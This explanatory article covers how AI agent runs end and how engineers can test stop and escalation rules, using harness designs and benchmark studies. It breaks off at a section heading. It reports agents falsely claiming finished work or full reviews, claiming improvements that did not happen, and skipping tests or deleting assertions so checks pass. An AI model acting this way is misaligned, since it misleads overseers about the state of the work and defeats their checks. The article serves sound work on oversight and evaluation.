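# Testing in advance whether an AI agent will stop when it should

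## How an agent run ends and control returns to a person

An AI agent is a language model that other software calls repeatedly and supplies with tools such as a shell, a file editor, a browser or a database client. Engineers give agents work that takes hours, such as moving a code base to a new library or tracking down a test that fails one time in fifty, and leave them unsupervised. An *unattended run* is the work an agent does between one human check and the next. The agent may end the run too early and label half-finished work as complete. It may also continue past the point at which a person should have taken over, and spend money or make changes without authorization. The rule that ends the run largely determines how often either happens, and an engineer can test that rule beforehand like any other component.

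### The loop and the harness

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a loop. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the software calls the model, performs the actions in the model's output, and repeats. In each call, the software sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far. The model returns text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software executes any request, such as running the tests, appends the result to the conversation, and calls the model again.

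A language model relies on ordinary code around it, called the *harness*, to run its tool calls, start each turn and end the run. After every reply, the harness either calls the model again or does not. A *turn* is one stretch of agent work, after which the harness either continues the run or stops it. In a coding agent, a turn usually lasts until the model replies without requesting a tool, so it may contain one model call or dozens. Some frameworks count individual model calls instead and name them steps, so a cap of 20 steps and a cap of 20 turns can allow very different amounts of work.

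Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), by the team behind the coding agent Claude Code, sorts loops by what starts and stops them. In the simplest kind, a person sends a prompt and the agent works until the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. A goal-based loop runs until the agent reaches a stated goal or a maximum number of turns. A loop on a timer runs until somebody cancels it or the work is complete. An event or a schedule can also start a routine with nobody present. Each task in the routine ends when it meets its goal, but the routine runs until a person turns it off.

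### Conditions for handing back control

Suppose an engineer leaves an agent overnight to migrate an authentication module to a new interface. The agent is to work until all authentication tests pass, the lint step (an automatic check for style and likely errors in source code) is clean, and no other test file has changed. It must stop after 20 turns even if those conditions aren't met, and it must ask before touching the production database. The first three conditions follow the samples in Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the documentation for a Claude Code command.

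Each clause of that instruction is a *return-of-control condition*, a condition set before the run that requires the agent to stop and hand the work back to a person. The clauses about tests, lint and test files together form a *completion condition*, which is met when the task is done. The clause about the database is an *escalation condition*, which is met when a person must make a decision before the agent continues. The 20 turns are meant as a *hard limit*, a cap on turns, time, tokens or money that ordinary code enforces regardless of the model's output. They are a hard limit only if code, rather than the model, counts the turns. If the task turns out to be impossible, for instance because the new interface lacks a function the module needs, that is also an escalation condition, because a person has to change the task or drop it.

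The engineer's intent, the written condition and the verdict on that condition are easy to confuse. The engineer wants people to be able to log in under the new interface and nothing else to break. The written condition covers only tests, lint and files. The verdict is the result of a check, at the end of a turn, on whether the written condition holds.

Suppose the agent deals with the last failing authentication test by marking it as skipped. With many test runners, the suite then exits without an error. The written condition arguably holds, so a check that returns "met" is correct, but the engineer still finds the login broken in the morning. Preventing this requires another clause in the condition, not a better check. If instead the tests fail and the check returns "met" because the agent's last message claimed that they pass, the fault is in the check rather than the condition's wording.

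There are two kinds of checks. A *deterministic check* uses ordinary code, such as a test suite or a database query, and gives the same verdict on the same state. An *LLM judge* is a language model asked whether a condition written in words has been met.

### Two errors with unequal costs

A *false accept* is a verdict that the condition holds when it does not. A *false refusal* is a verdict that the condition does not hold when it does. Their rates per check are conditional probabilities:

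a = P(verdict "met" | the condition does not hold)

b = P(verdict "not met" | the condition holds)

The false-accept and false-refusal rates have different denominators. If a migration takes twelve turns, a check after every turn has eleven chances for a false accept before its first chance for a false refusal. Measuring either rate requires states for which someone has already established the right answer. A *snapshot* is a saved state of a run, including its history, that an engineer can use to test a stop decision repeatedly.

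What an error costs depends on the kind of condition.

| | False accept | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Completion condition | Premature stop: the run ends as complete while work remains | Overrun: the agent works on after it should have handed back control |
| Escalation condition | A needless question, and an idle agent until somebody answers | Overrun: the agent acts without the decision a person should have made |

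In a completion check, a false accept usually does more harm than a false refusal. If the check wrongly accepts after turn 4, the agent does no more work that night, and the engineer may merge unfinished code because it was labeled complete. A false refusal adds one unnecessary turn, after which the check runs again. A false refusal can do more harm when turns are expensive or when the agent tends to spoil finished code if sent back to work.

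For escalation, by contrast, failing to ask is the worse error, because the agent may then make a change to production data that nobody can undo. A needless question about the database wastes only some hours of machine time and a minute of the engineer's attention.

A rule that always stops has no false refusals, and a rule that always continues has no false accepts. Neither is any use, and a little arithmetic shows what a real check has to beat. Let p be the share of checks at which an escalation condition holds, C_A the cost of a needless stop and C_R the cost of a missed one. The expected cost per check is

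(1 − p) · a · C_A + p · b · C_R.

In an invented example, one action in fifty touches production data, a needless interruption counts as a loss of 1 unit, and an unauthorised write counts as a loss of 500. Let a be the share of harmless actions the agent stops for, and b the share of production actions it fails to stop for. The average loss per check is 0.98 if the agent always stops (a = 1, b = 0) and 10 if it never does (a = 0, b = 1). With both error rates at 5%, the loss is about 0.55, nearly all of it from missed stops. Halving b reduces the loss to 0.30, while halving a reduces it only to 0.52. If b rises to 10% and a stays at 5%, the loss is 1.05, which is worse than stopping every time.

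That sum overstates the benefit of interrupting every time, because it assumes the person keeps reading the questions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a security guideline from Amazon's cloud division, warns that sending every agent action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unlimited.

The formula does not apply to completion, where refusing to accept the work as done leads to another turn and another check. A rule that always stops would end the migration after one turn and mark it complete. A rule that always continues would run it to its hard limit every night, whether or not it was finished, and the engineer could not tell from how a run ended whether the work was done. A false accept rate is therefore close to worthless on its own, since the rule that always continues would have a rate of zero.

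### Where the stop signal comes from

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, reviewed the documentation of 17 widely used agent frameworks to see what the harness uses to decide when to stop. In 13 of them, the harness acts on something the model generated. In three, framework code computes the decision from structured state or a counter. They left CrewAI unclassified. Its documentation describes a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion.

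| What the harness reads | What ends the run | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | The model returns only text | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's prebuilt agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A terminal tool | The model calls a tool reserved for finishing | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic) |
| A marker in the text | A message contains an agreed string | CAMEL, AutoGen |
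| A model signal of undocumented form | The model indicates that it has finished | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| Code outside the model | An event, a test on stored state, or a counter | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |

Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage, not at random, so the figure of 13 out of 17 applies only to these frameworks at the time of reading. The categories also overlap. LangGraph also lets a developer route on stored state, and several frameworks that rely on the model to end a run have a counter as a backup. Semantic Kernel is in the last row only because it caps iterations, at five by default. The cap limits the work but does not test whether it is finished, so only two of the 17 frameworks normally end a run by having code examine state.

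The same researchers then read the source code of five systems that ship inside products, including the home automation system Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands. All five check whether the reply contains tool calls. Home Assistant also caps runs at 10 iterations, and OpenHands at 500. In OpenHands, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", even if the agent stopped halfway through the job. The software also has a "stuck" status, which it uses elsewhere.

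Ending a run when the model replies without a tool call requires no extra instruction, which probably explains why the rule is popular. But a model that pauses to explain itself or announce its next step produces the same signal as one that has finished. When Wang and colleagues ran agents under such a rule, 45.5% of the runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

A terminal tool, which the model calls to signal that it has finished, removes some of the ambiguity. Vercel's *Loop Control*, the documentation for a widely used JavaScript toolkit, describes a setup in which the developer forces the model to call a tool at every step and supplies one named "done" that has no code behind it. Calling "done" ends the loop because there is nothing to execute, and a stray remark can no longer end the run. The model can still call "done" when the task is unfinished.

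Markers are more error-prone. Vercel's sample code stops the loop when the string "ANSWER:" appears in the text of any step so far. A model that writes, alongside a tool call, that it will later give its result after "ANSWER:" would also stop the loop. Developers can make the match stricter, but any marker in free text can still stop a run by mistake.

All three signals come from the model doing the work, and the accuracy of such self-reports varies with the model and the stage of the task. Tool designers have therefore added a check between the model's signal and the end of the run.

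### Claude Code's /goal, step by step

In Claude Code that further check is the /goal command. The engineer types it with a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the agent starts work at once with the condition as its instruction. When the model finishes a turn, the harness looks for work still running in the background, such as a second agent or a long shell command, before handing back control. If it finds any, it postpones the check until a turn ends with nothing running. After half an hour of waiting, a reminder comes due, in which Claude Code lists the running tasks and tells the agent to read their output and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next reminder follows an hour later, and further ones every two hours.

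With nothing in the background, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one of Anthropic's Haiku models when the session runs on the company's own interface. This evaluator is an LLM judge, and it returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance for the agent.
- "Met" clears the goal and leaves an "achieved" entry in the transcript.
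- "Impossible" clears the goal too and leaves a "failed" entry with the reason.

The judge can also end a run wrongly by returning the third verdict, "impossible", by mistake. If this happens at one in the morning, the engineer loses the rest of the night's work, just as with a mistaken "met", but can at least see from the verdict that the work is unfinished.

The evaluator judges only what the conversation contains and does not run commands or open files. Anthropic therefore advises engineers to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, with a measurable end state and a stated way to prove it. For the migration, "all authentication tests pass" works if the agent runs the tests and the output appears in the conversation. "No other test file has changed" is harder to verify. If the agent never lists its changes, the evaluator has to infer the answer from the absence of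 visible edits, and the conversation may not show that a script rewrote a test file as a side effect. A safer condition requires the agent to run a command that lists every changed file after the last edit.

Anthropic presents the design as independent because a fresh model, rather than the one doing the work, decides whether the task is complete. The judgement is independent, but it relies on evidence that comes through the working agent, which chooses what to run and when. How often such judges err when given this kind of evidence is a separate empirical question.

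A goal can also end, or be left open, without a verdict. If the agent keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, Claude Code prints a warning and returns control with the goal still set. Four kinds of error clear the goal: a failed login, an exhausted credit balance, a conversation too long for the model even after automatic summarising, and an unavailable model. After a dropped connection or an overloaded server, recent versions retry up to three times in an interactive session and then pause the goal. A rate limit pauses it immediately. An engineer who runs goals overnight can expect to find one paused some mornings.

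Setting a goal does not change what the agent may do without approval. In manual mode, the migration pauses at the first command that the settings do not already allow, until someone responds. In auto mode, Claude Code approves tool calls itself, though a classifier can deny them, so the migration can run overnight unattended.

A completion check can override an agent's attempt to hand control back to a person. If the agent correctly ends its turn with a question about the production database, but the tests do not pass yet, the evaluator returns "not yet met" and Claude Code starts another turn. The guard against idle turns returns control to the engineer only if the agent repeats its question for several turns without using a tool. One remedy is to extend the completion condition so that the goal also ends when the next step needs a decision about the database, but this helps only if the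 evaluator recognises that such a decision is needed.

### A script or the working model as the check

The /goal command is a convenient form of a more general mechanism, the Stop hook. A hook is a command or prompt that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in its operation, and a Stop hook runs whenever the model finishes responding. A Stop hook is defined in a settings file and applies to every session in that file's scope, whereas a goal applies only to the current session. More importantly, a Stop hook can be a script, so the decision to stop doesn't have to depend on what the conversation contains. For the migration, the script would run the authentication tests and the linter, list the changed test files, and let the agent stop only if all three results are right.

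According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Stop hook that exits with code 2 blocks the stop, and its error message goes to the agent as the reason to continue. Exit code 0 signals no objection. On most events, according to Anthropic's guide to hooks, Claude Code treats any other exit code without valid structured output as a fault in the hook and lets the action proceed. Test runners commonly exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a hook that consists of only the test command could let the agent stop when tests fail. Anthropic's sample script for a related event, marking a task as completed, runs the tests and exits with code 2 if any fail.

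Claude Code overrides even a correct script and ends the turn after the hook has blocked it from ending eight times in a row with no tool call in between, unless the engineer has raised that cap. The cap keeps a turn from continuing forever when the script's condition can never be met. Because of this override, an engineer can't conclude from the end of a turn that the script accepted.

Anthropic offers an intermediate option, the agent hook, in which a second agent reads files and runs tools for up to 50 turns before returning a decision. The second agent could inspect the repository itself, which the /goal evaluator cannot do. The company labels agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production use.

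OpenAI's Codex has a command of the same name, but the working model itself judges whether the goal is complete. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model marks the goal complete after an audit that compares the objective with concrete evidence (files changed, commands run, tests passed). Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear the goal, or change its state to "budget-limited". When the budget runs out, Codex is to stop substantive work, summarise its progress and name the next useful step. OpenAI states that reaching the budget is not the same as completing the objective.

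The Codex model can rerun the tests before it declares the goal complete, but it is grading its own work, and the requirement to audit the evidence is a prompt instruction, which a model can follow badly. Claude Code uses a separate evaluator, but that evaluator can't run tests and sees only the working model's transcript. A script in a Stop hook avoids both problems for conditions that can be checked by a script.

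Codex also stops a possible idle loop sooner. It suppresses the next automatic turn after a single one without a tool call, while Claude Code allows eight by default. For tasks that may turn out to be impossible, OpenAI recommends including a "blocked stop condition" in the goal text, which tells the agent to stop and report the paths it tried, the evidence, the blocker and the input it needs. In the migration, this condition would apply to the missing function in the new interface.

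### Limits in words and limits in code

Anthropic suggests bounding a goal with a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". In *Loop engineering* the company calls this an explicit turn cap, but that term is too strong. According to Anthropic's description elsewhere, the agent reports its progress against the clause each turn, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the clause has been met. The clause is therefore another condition expressed in words, with its own false accept rate and false refusal rate, and does not meet the definition of a hard limit.

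The turn count can be wrong. A long session fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and Claude Code then replaces the older conversation with a summary, which can lose details. If someone resumes an interrupted session, the goal survives but the turn counter in its status display restarts from zero. A condition such as "tests pass or 20 turns have gone by" also holds when the turns run out, so under the documented rules a correct evaluator returns "met" and the transcript gains an "achieved" entry. Only the short reason beside that entry distinguishes a migration that ran out of turns from one that finished. Codex avoids this by keeping "complete" and "budget-limited" as separate states.

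In the Vercel toolkit, a counter in the program's code stops the standard agent after 20 steps unless the developer sets another number. The toolkit logs a warning when this default cuts off a loop that could have continued. A developer can also write a condition that estimates the run's cost from the total tokens and a price, then ends the loop once the estimate passes 50 cents. The estimate is only as accurate as the prices the developer enters, but no message from the model can prevent the stop. One built-in setting removes the 20-step default, and WorkflowAgent, a different agent class in the toolkit, does not have it.

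An engineer can also set a real limit on a Claude Code goal from outside. In non-interactive mode, a goal runs as a single process until it resolves, and an operating-system timer can end that process after six hours. The timer may cut the agent off in the middle of an edit, so it should be set well beyond the expected length of the run, with the 20-turn clause as a gentler, earlier stop.

A hard limit bounds the damage from every other error in the stop rule, but reaching it doesn't show how the task went. If an overnight code migration hits its cap, the engineer knows the most the run could have cost but has to look at the code to see what state the migration is in.

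### Escalation in code

The requirement to ask before touching the production database can also be enforced outside the prompt. A hook that runs before each tool call can inspect the command and either refuse it, whatever permission mode the session is in, or ask the user to approve it. In non-interactive mode, the hook can end the turn and save the pending call so that a surrounding program can collect an answer and resume. The Vercel loop also ends when a tool call needs approval. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service uses "return of control" in a narrower sense than this section does, for a feature that passes the agent's proposed function call to the application, which may show it to a person, change it or reject it.

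AWS recommends using rules in ordinary code to decide which calls need human review. It advises against leaving the decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, since hostile text in that content could lead the model to rate a dangerous action as harmless. Its baseline lets read-only operations proceed, requires one reviewer for low-risk writes, and sets stricter approval for data deletion, financial transactions and messages to outsiders. A language model may also assess a call, but the rules then check its assessment.

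For the migration, such a rule could simply block any command that contains the address of the production database. But the agent might run an existing script that opens the connection without the address appearing in the command, and missing a command like that is a more serious error than blocking a harmless one. Withholding the database password from the agent's environment would prevent most of these misses, but the command would then fail when it would have been more useful for the agent to ask a question.

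During an overnight run, nobody is there to answer the agent's questions. AWS treats an approval step without a timeout as a design fault because the agent can wait indefinitely. It recommends passing the question to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation. If the migration reaches the database step at two in the morning, the agent can continue with work that does not depend on the engineer's answer, or stop and wait for it.

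## How accurately models report that their work is finished

Most agent frameworks end a run when the working model signals that it should end, so the run ends at the right time only if the model judges the state of the task correctly and signals it in the form the harness requires. An agent can claim completion while work remains, finish the work without noticing, fail to recognize that the task is impossible as set, or judge the state correctly but omit the required signal. A benchmark that records only whether the task succeeded cannot distinguish these four failures, so several research groups have begun to score the agent's report separately.

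### Progress reports checked against the real state

In the benchmark τ²-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as slow mobile data. Wang and colleagues added a requirement that the agent end every message to the customer with a tag for its current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task unfinished, or completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checked the environment's state before looking at the agent's tag. They could not tell from the state whether an agent was still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag before the first action.

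Eleven models ran all 114 telecom tasks. Seven attached the tag to at least 93.2% of their messages, and the other four attached it to at most 10.1%. The table covers those seven and Claude Opus 5, which ran only some of the tasks. "Mid-task" means the agent had changed something but not yet finished.

| Model | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
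| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (wrapper removed) | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (wrapper removed) | 100% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 16% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (106 tasks) | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | about 54% | 92.9% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a structured data format, without being asked to, so the strict parser rejected all of its tags and scored it zero throughout. The table shows its figures after the researchers removed the wrapper, as they also did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

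GPT-5.5 reported its stage correctly 99.4% of the time before its first action, but only 11.5% of the time mid-task. This drop matters less for stopping than its size suggests. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left, so a harness that stops on "completed" would have correctly carried on. The other 10–18% claimed completion too early. For GPT-5.5, that is roughly 9–16% of mid-task reports, which would be the false accept rate *a* of a harness that relied on the tag alone. The false refusal rate *b* would be about 13%. For Astra, *a* would be zero mid-task and *b* about 52%.

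Most of Astra's errors after completion occurred in two situations. Twenty of the tasks properly end with a transfer to a human, and Astra never used the "completed" tag after the transfer (0 of 18 reports). It also never used the tag in 42 reports on other finished tasks where the customer had not yet written something like "works" or "thanks". Of the other 75 reports, 65 were right. Wang and colleagues used a keyword search to find customers' confirmations, and they do not conclude that caution causes the errors. But an overnight migration has no customer present to confirm the result, so a model that waits for confirmation could keep working long after the tests pass.

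In ordinary dialogues the researchers could not control where in the conversation the reports occurred, so they also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In one, the user wants a meeting moved and the participants notified, and the script stops after the move. The whole history is fixed text, including the agent's earlier turns. Before the model replies, code determines from the scripted state whether a report is due and which stage it should name. A parser then classifies the reply as a correct report, a report naming the wrong stage, a malformed report, a missing report, or a tool call made where a report was due.

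Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported far less accurately before the end of the task than at the end, by 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose gap was 4.2 points with a confidence interval that includes zero, though its accuracy still fell to 34.5% after the first completed step. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.5 mostly named the wrong stage, whereas the models tested on StageIF mostly left the report out or called the next tool instead. Claude Opus 5's accuracy at the end of the task was 63.6% on τ²-bench but 98.8% on StageIF. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model's reporting accuracy in one setting will hold in another, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a ranking.

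### Claiming completion too early

In one τ²-bench run without a customer, a GPT model measured a connection speed of 27.5 Mbps where the task required at least 200, then called the tool that ends the run. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often failed runs end with a claim of success. Of 9,876 runs by eight models from τ²-bench's public leaderboard, 1,730 had failed the benchmark's check of the final state. Advani used text patterns to sort the failed runs' closing messages, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as false successes and phrases such as "I'm unable to" as honest failures. The patterns agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

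False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check whether the phone works. Advani suggests this independent check as a defence, but notes that one such domain is not enough evidence to prove it works. Because most runs succeeded, the 616 false successes were only about 6% of all runs. If nearly every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false.

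Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark of email, payment and shopping tasks in which some agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". The models are old (GPT-4o and Llama 3 among them), and the count leaves out runs that ended without an entry, so the figure is a poor estimate for current agents.

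Current agents often claim to have completed a review when they have left files unopened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran the proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools. All the files fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of any tool call, but the agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An LLM judge with the list of unopened files then classified each agent's final account. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

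Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and mentioned the gap in the rest. Claude Fable 5 made the false claim in 73.6% of its incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 did so in only 9.8%, but in 65.9% it said nothing about the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file, as expected, since they had read less. The false claim also hides the omission from whoever has to decide whether the work needs another pass. In the migration, an agent would be making the same kind of claim if it reported updating every caller of the old interface after looking at only two thirds of them.

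The agent in these reviews could have checked its own record of tool calls. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied a task in which the agent had no access to the evidence. The agent edited a signup page over six cycles to increase signups, which a simulator on an isolated network computed from features of the page such as its size and number of steps. Across nine runs, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed flat or fell in 56% of those cycles.

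When the loop relied on the agent's own claims to decide whether to accept changes, it kept every change. In one run, three good changes raised signups from 33 to 104, then three plausible ones, including a customer testimonial, lowered them to 91. Across the three runs of this kind, signups peaked at an average of 95.0 and ended at an average of 76.7. The agent never saw the simulator's workings, so its claims were closer to predictions than to reports of finished work. The study is a small pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement, and Park and Choi call it preliminary. It is enough to support the narrow point that a signal that is positive every time carries no information about when to stop.

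### Finishing without noticing

A coding agent can run tests to check its work, but a household robot has to judge from its camera whether, for example, a lamp is on. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models make this kind of judgement in simulated houses. The agent received one first-person image per step and no confirmation that an action had worked. It had to end each episode by reporting the result, and code compared that report with the hidden state of the house. One score measured whether the house ended in the right state, and a second measured whether it did so and the agent also reported it correctly.

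Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the right state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 episodes, but their scores fell to 37.1% and 17.4% when a correct report was also required. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it ran out of steps without making any report. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were navigation. When models reported correctly, they did so on average within two steps of reaching the goal, so an agent that has continued for many steps past the goal is unlikely to be about to report.

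Other models erred in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely reported success in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Among the ten models that the researchers examined closely, 65–88% of false reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the model misjudged the scene or used the report as a way to end the task.

In another test, the agent was told when its path was blocked or an object was out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points, and its rate of completed and correctly reported tasks rose by only 0.9 points. So a change that reduces early claims of completion may produce an agent that never stops, and an engineer who measures only *a* would count the change as a success.

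The setting is harsh, and Chen and colleagues do not extend their results beyond it. A coding agent gets text back from nearly every action. Park and Choi's pilot includes a case closer to office work, in which a page had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading it. After it met all five, the agent kept polishing the wording and adding placeholders, and claimed improvements. But the loop called for a new change in every cycle, so the agent may have had little choice.

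### Carrying on when the task cannot be done

If the migration needs a function that the new interface lacks, the agent should stop and say so. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair use the same simulated tools and data, but one contains a change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing or broken tool or two records that contradict each other. A model earns credit for a pair only if it acts in the original version and refuses or asks for clarification in the altered one. Stopping silently does not count, nor does taking the action and apologising afterwards. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and choosing at random between acting and refusing earns at most 25%.

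Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem too late. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so a better score on an ordinary coding benchmark is little evidence that a model will stop when it should.

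Some altered tasks are impossible, some lack a detail that the user could supply, and others carry a risk that calls for a person's decision, so the benchmark covers more escalation conditions than impossibility alone. Luo and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues cite as concurrent, study the narrower question of when an agent should stop acting, using adapted web, terminal and question-answering tasks.

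An agent that cannot finish a task may report that it has finished. Wang and colleagues tested this at the StageIF checkpoint where only the first of two steps is done. They removed the tool for the second step and added a field to the tool result that assigned that step to another system. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of replies, though the state of the user's task had not changed.

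The researchers made both changes together, so the rise does not measure the effect of either alone. They also point out that a model may have meant "nothing remains for me to do", which would be a sensible reading of the field and would not show a false belief about the task. In a follow-up that varied the conditions separately, withdrawing the tool raised false completion in all eight models tested. Whatever the model means, the harness ends the run and labels it complete. If an engineer withholds the production database password so that the agent has to ask for it, the agent may instead finish everything else and report the migration as done.

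### Leaving out the signal

A model can do the work correctly and still fail the run because its messages lack a signal the harness can read. Wang and colleagues compared two rules for ending a run on 12 simulated tasks, with eight models and 576 runs per rule. Under the first, the session ended if the model sent a message without a required stage tag. Under the second, the harness handed control to a simulated user whenever the model replied without a tool call. Models completed 40.8% of the tasks under the first rule and 53.8% under the second, a difference of 13.0 points (95% interval 7.1 to 19.4).

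Missing tags ended 22.7% of the marker runs, compared with only 1.6% for premature claims of completion. But two models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs lost to missing tags, and one of the eight models did better with the marker than without it.

The comparison does not isolate the stopping rule, because only the marker runs included the reporting instructions, which may have changed how the models worked. The researchers also state that it is not evidence that the wrong mid-task tags on τ²-bench caused any task to fail. It does show that requiring a tag and penalizing its omission can together do more harm than early claims do.

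The models did much better at a simpler task. When told to attach a marker only to the final reply, nine models did so 99.0% of the time at the end of the task. When told to include a stage tag throughout, they got it right at 97.8% of finished checkpoints but only 43.7% of earlier ones. Reminders helped a little, but supplying the true stage in the prompt barely helped, which suggests that not knowing the stage was not the main obstacle. A harness that needs a marker should therefore require it only on the final reply and treat its absence earlier as normal.

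If the marker is missing, the harness can ask the model what stage it has reached. In a further test, models answered a separate question about their current stage correctly 98.12% of the time. The correct answer was always "still gathering information", so the test could not have detected a model that always gives that answer. When six models that had claimed completion on unfinished tasks were asked again, they repeated the claim in all 820 follow-ups.

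### What has changed in newer models

Across the four OpenAI models in the τ²-bench table, in order of release, mid-task accuracy rose from 5.8% to 100%, while accuracy after completion fell from 88.9% to 48.1%. A small probe of Anthropic's models on eight tasks showed a similar pattern in mid-task accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 5 right 6% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 right 78%. Wang and colleagues caution that reasoning settings and simulated customers differed between runs, so the trend can't be attributed to model generation alone. The shift is mostly an improvement for a completion check, where accepting unfinished work usually does more harm than rejecting finished work.

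Whether newer models are less likely to claim completion too early depends on the task. Astra made no such claim in any of 726 mid-task reports, but all of them came from telecom, where Advani found false success to be rare even among earlier models. The results for file review are less favourable. Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of its runs and Sonnet 5 in 25%, but when files remained unopened, Fable 5 claimed a full review more often than Sonnet 5 (73.6% against 64.0%). It also admitted more often that it hadn't opened every file (24.5% against 17.3%), because it almost never left the matter unmentioned, as Sonnet 5 sometimes did.

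Whether a model omits the signal now seems to depend more on the particular model and format than on the model's age. Qwen3.8-Max, a recent model, was among the four that usually left out the tag on τ²-bench. Astra included a readable tag in all but one of 1,091 replies, but always inside the wrapper that a strict parser rejects. An engineer could fix that with a few lines of code.

There is no comparable sign of improvement on impossible tasks. The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models that Liu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so their results don't show how often Astra or Opus 5 would stop and say that the new interface lacks the function.

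## Automated checks that can be trusted to end a run

An agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence, so the harness needs better evidence before it ends an unattended run and labels the work complete. For the authentication migration, the obvious candidate is a script that runs the tests. A pass is a good reason to stop only if the harness ran the script itself, the agent could not change the script, the same code always gets the same result, a pass means that people can log in, and a correct migration does not fail. Careful setup can mostly ensure the first three conditions. The last two are much harder to establish, and most of the published evidence concerns them.

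### Running, protecting and repeating the check

An agent told to run all checks before finishing has to remember the instruction, choose the right command, read the output correctly and report the result in its last message. Sarajčić (2026), in *The agent said it ran the checks*, points out that any of these steps can fail while the final message still looks fine, and recommends running the checks from a Stop hook instead. He also found that Codex can report a completed turn and return exit code 0 after the hook has used up its allowed attempts without a pass. A program that launches the migration and reads only the exit code would then label failed work complete. The engineer can avoid this by having the hook write its verdict to a file the agent cannot access, along with the version of the code it tested, so that a pass from before the agent's last edit is not mistaken for a pass on the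 final code.

Agents sometimes satisfy or alter a check without doing the task. The engineer's condition for the migration allows this because it forbids changes only to *other* test files. The agent has to be able to edit the authentication tests, since any that call the old interface need new calls, but it can then also delete an assertion or skip a test. One solution is to write, before the run, a few tests that log in through the public web page, which the migration shouldn't change. The script can run these from a directory the agent can't write to, with its own copies of the test runner's and linter's settings, and count a skipped test as a failure.

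A test suite that depends on the clock, the network or random data can pass on one run and fail on the next, even if the code hasn't changed. If each of 40 authentication tests independently fails by chance 1% of the time, the suite rejects correct code in 33% of runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The agent then receives a misleading error message and may start changing code that works.

Chance can also hide a fault. If the migrated login fails one time in fifty because two requests collide, a single test will miss the fault 98% of the time. The test would have to run 149 times before the probability of missing the fault fell below 5%. Engineers often rerun an unstable suite until it passes, but doing that here would almost certainly let an intermittent fault through. It is better to run the suite a few dozen times on the unchanged module before the night begins and repair any test whose result varies.

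### Passing tests without the intended result

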